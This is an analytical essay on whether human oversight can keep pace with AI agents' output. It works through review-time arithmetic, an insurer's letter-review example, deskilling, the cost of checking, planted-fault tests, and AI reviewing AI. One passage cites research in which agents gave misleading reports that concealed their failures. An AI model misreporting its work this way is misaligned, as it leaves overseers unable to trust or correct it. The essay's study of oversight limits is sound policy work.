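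The same ratio limits how closely people can check the work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do about three days' work for every day its human researchers do. The next table converts this ratio, and those in Anthropic's forecasts, into the time a person who did nothing else would have for checking each hour's worth of work.

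| Claim or forecast | Work to check, per person | Time to check an hour's worth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in September 2026 | 3 times one person's work | 20 minutes |
| 100 people do the work of 1,000 | 10 times | 6 minutes |
| 100 people do the work of 10,000 | 100 times | 36 seconds |
| 100 people do the work of 100,000 | 1,000 times | 3.6 seconds |

The last two rows come from the future that Anthropic considers likeliest, in which people still judge the results.

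Overseers don't need to follow every hour of the work, because some results are much quicker to check than to produce. If an agent's task was to make a program run faster, someone can time the program. But overseers with only a few seconds for each hour of an agent's work would mostly be reading summaries written by AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done, including reports that concealed failures.

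Anthropic has already run into this limit and calls human code review "a new bottleneck". Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing one engineer's code used to take a colleague five hours a week, reviewing eight times as much would take 40 hours, a full working week. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are probably a better measure of reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read them.

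### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic's reviewers mostly learned to write code before Claude could do it for them. One employee quoted in the company's article had written no code for about five months. Nobody knows how long people who stop writing code stay good at judging it, since the evidence on skill loss is mixed. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are impressions, not measurements, but business leaders are the ones who would have to pay for a remedy.

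Catalini and colleagues worry about the loss of entry-level training. They also worry that the remaining experts help build their own replacements by turning what they know into training data.

Informal teaching may also disappear. According to Kahn, some teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours, where experts answer colleagues' questions, because agents now answer them. This probably saves the experts a lot of time, but during office hours experts also see what their colleagues misunderstand, and less experienced people hear how an expert thinks about a problem.

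European law requires overseers to be competent, but Article 14 contains no test of whether they are. Organizations also used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since the July 2026 regulation they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### A reviewer's week

Suppose an insurer uses AI to write letters to customers, and one reviewer has to approve 1,000 of them in a 40-hour week. That leaves 2.4 minutes per letter, with no breaks. If 5% of the letters are faulty, the reviewer sees 50 bad ones a week. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 5 through, and one who catches 60% lets 20 through.

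| Letters per week | Minutes per letter | Faulty letters | Missed at a 90% catch rate | Missed at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 5% are faulty | 2.4 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 2,000, of which 5% are faulty | 1.2 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000, of which 1% are faulty | 2.4 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

The catch rates are invented, but they show why volume matters so much. If the insurer doubles the number of letters and this lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 60%, 40 bad letters reach customers instead of 5.

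If better software gets only 1% of letters wrong, the reviewer meets a bad one about every four hours, which is the kind of uneventful watching that Bainbridge warned about. If the reviewer then catches only 60% of them, four bad letters get through each week, compared with five when a careful reviewer checked the worse software. Customers are slightly better off, but the reviewer now stops six bad letters a week instead of 45. An insurer that looked only at complaints would conclude that its oversight was working well.

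### How well people check machines

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

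Because the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, few tested systems like current ones. Margondai and colleagues point out that many used simple software that sorted cases into categories, and that results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The pattern behind the average is more useful, because AI has become better than people at many more tasks since 2023.

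A person can make a good system worse by correcting things that were right. Suppose the share of faulty letters is $p$, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of them, and the reviewer also spoils a share $s$ of the good letters by changing something that was correct. Review reduces the number of bad letters only if

$$c\,p > s\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 letters, fixing 60% of the faulty ones and spoiling 1% of the good ones. If 5% of the letters are faulty, the reviewer fixes 30 and spoils about 10, leaving about 30 bad letters instead of 50. If 1% are faulty, the same reviewer, working just as accurately, fixes 6 and again spoils about 10, so about 14 bad letters go out, compared with 10 without review.

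Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors without it, although the model did well by itself. In a 2023 study, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with what they already knew. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions only the opposite mistake, relying too much on the machine. An overseer with the legal power to overrule a system also needs to know when not to overrule it.

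Overseers may find it hard to learn whether a machine's judgment is better than their own. A doctor who overrules the software and sends a patient home may never find out whether the software was right. Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gürkan in which this lack of feedback can keep people from ever learning which judgment is better.

The medical results may not carry over to programmers, who get faster feedback because faulty code often breaks something. But the evidence on code review is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Either better code or less careful review could explain that trend. Anthropic's figures for how often Claude's coding sessions succeed don't show which explanation is right, since a copy of Claude judges the sessions.

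Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require officials to oversee software that helps make public decisions. Some forbid fully automated decisions, and others protect an official's discretion or require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies rely on. Worse, governments can use the presence of an overseer to justify adopting flawed software, and agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

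Green's evidence predates chatbots and covers only governments, whose software was often a simple risk score. Article 14 is in some ways better than the policies Green studied, because it puts duties on the developer and requires the tools that overseers need. Still, Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like this include little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

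### When checking costs more than it saves

A firm with good reviewers may still decide not to use them. Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of having people verify it. They note that the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results a person could check in seconds. Long projects carried out by agents are also becoming cheap to automate, but they are too expensive for people to check, a combination Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

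The insurer's letters show why a firm might drop human review that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a faulty letter does $100 of harm, of which the insurer bears $20 in complaints and refunds and the customer bears the rest. Reviewing a letter costs the insurer $2. If 5% of letters are faulty and the reviewer catches 90% of the faults, each review prevents $4.50 of harm on average but saves the insurer only 90 cents. The insurer makes more money by sending the letters unchecked, although customers would gain more from each review than it costs.

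Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason. If the insurer had to pay for all the harm, each $2 review would save it $4.50. But liability doesn't keep reviewers employed forever. Once only 1% of the letters are faulty, each review prevents just 90 cents of harm, so checking every letter costs more than it saves overall. Checking everything remains worthwhile where a single fault can do great damage, as in medicine or in software that runs a power grid.

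The theory assumes that human biology keeps the cost of checking high, which may be too pessimistic. Better tools have made some checks much faster, and firms can arrange work so that faults show up by themselves. The claim that firms will skip checks that mainly protect other people doesn't depend on biology, and it seems much more likely to be right.

### Practice, and who pays for it

The obvious way to preserve overseers' skill is to keep some of the work manual. Singh and colleagues list several methods that institutions use:

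- setting aside places or times in which nobody uses AI
- requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI
- having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer

The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. Asking people to judge first makes it harder for them to simply adopt the AI's answer.

However, practicing by hand reduces output. Suppose a claims handler finishes 100 claims a day with AI and 60 by hand, and the software is out of service one day in 50. Working by hand one day in ten means 40 fewer claims every ten days. If that practice lets the handler finish 60 claims during an outage instead of 40, it adds 20 claims every 50 days, or 4 every ten days. The practice loses ten times as many claims as it adds. It could still be worthwhile in a hospital or a nuclear plant, where an outage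 can kill people.

The handler may also take the skill to another employer. In a two-period model by Singh and colleagues, a firm chooses how much work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they learn the most from it. If workers can leave, the result depends on how much they care about what a job teaches them. When they care little, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave. When they care a lot, firms may offer practice to attract them, but it tends to go to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, since they gain the most in the labor market from extra skill. Beginners, who would have to become the next overseers, could then get the least practice.

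In the model, firms can't compete on pay, which is only partly true of most office jobs. More reliable AI can also reduce practice in the model, because firms expect to need the worker's skill less often. A regulator could counter this by requiring workers to handle a certain number of cases without AI, and Europe's unfinished standards would be a natural place for such a rule.

### Caps, tests and procedures

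Limiting how much each person reviews should help with attention, but it requires more reviewers. If the insurer gave its reviewers six minutes per letter instead of 2.4, it would need two and a half reviewers for 1,000 letters and would pay them $5,000 a week instead of $2,000. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 60% to 90%, the insurer would stop 15 more bad letters a week at an added cost of $200 each, which makes sense only if a bad letter costs more than that.

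Competition makes it harder for a company to cap its agents' output so that people can keep up, because its rivals might not cap theirs. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause its development of advanced AI if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest cheaper measures, such as rotating people between tasks, teaching them to recognize fatigue, and adding pauses at important points so that approval doesn't become automatic. They also want developers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's capability.

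A sensible procedure may still fail in practice. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the pairs were told to discuss a plan on a video call, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. They finished far fewer documents than the pairs who could work however they liked, and their documents were worse on average. Of the 165 people in the procedure group whose behavior Farach and colleagues could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The two groups also worked at different times of day, so the differences may not be due to the procedure alone. The procedure wasn't designed for oversight, but the results suggest that oversight rules could fail too if nobody tests them with the people who have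 to follow them.

Testing overseers directly would avoid much of this guesswork. The insurer could slip 50 letters with known faults into the reviewer's weekly pile. A reviewer who catches 90% would find about 45, and one who catches 60% would find about 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The test would take about two hours of the reviewer's week. The insurer could also use it to check whether a cap, a rotation or a day of manual work had made any difference.

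Planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what mistakes the next model will make. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted ones. But a firm or regulator that doesn't test its overseers can't know whether they catch 90% or 60% of the faults. Green similarly proposed that a government agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it adopts the software.

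### Using AI to check AI

If people can't keep up with overseeing machines, other machines might be able to help. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before it is merged. When the company ran this review on old code, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool can catch some bugs that people don't.

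In the insurer's case, a tool that caught a third of the faults would cut 50 bad letters to about 33. A reviewer who caught 60% of those would let about 13 through, compared with 20 without the tool. This assumes the reviewer stays as alert as before. If the reviewer relaxed because a machine had already checked the letters, and caught only 40%, about 20 would get through, as many as without the tool. The same would happen if the tool caught only faults that the reviewer would have caught anyway.

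Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checks on AI work create false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same mistakes. Anthropic's result doesn't answer this objection well. The company says engineers wrote the code behind those past incidents, so it tested an AI system on human mistakes. A system might be much worse at noticing its own kind of mistake, and firms could find out by running the same test on code that Claude wrote.

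AI may be better suited to monitoring than these plans assume. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. At OpenAI, at least, agents are better at routine checking than at the hardest building work, which is nearly the opposite of what a plan assumes when it has AI do the work and people check it.

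### A few well-equipped specialists

Defenders of these plans can reply that oversight needs only a few experts with good tools to handle the cases that need them, not a person to check every output or a reviewer with 1,000 letters. Waymo's driverless cars work roughly this way. They complete rides without a driver and crash less often than human drivers do, as Singh and colleagues note. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for guidance to a remote specialist.

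The arithmetic partly supports the reply. Suppose the insurer's software flags the 50 letters it is least sure of, and 40 of those are faulty. One specialist has 48 minutes for each flagged letter and catches 95% of the faults, which is 38. Twelve faulty letters get through, compared with 20 if a hurried reviewer checked every letter and 5 if a careful one did. The software was confident about ten of those twelve and didn't flag them, so even a highly skilled specialist couldn't catch them.

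So the quality of the flags matters more than the quality of the specialist. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. Newer systems may report their confidence more accurately, but a firm would have to measure that for its own work. It could have someone check a random sample of the letters the software didn't flag.

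A small group is also much cheaper to keep in practice. If ten specialists each spend one day in ten working by hand, the firm pays the equivalent of one extra salary, far less than a serious accident would cost. It can choose people who are good at the work and pay them like air traffic controllers. But many cases may need attention at once. If a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights, hundreds of self-driving cars could need guidance in the same minute, and a team sized for ordinary days couldn't help them all.

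This answer makes the safety case for oversight more believable because the case no longer includes the claim that most workers will move into oversight. An insurer with ten specialists could keep a person in charge of every difficult letter, but the hundreds of employees who used to write the letters would no longer be involved.
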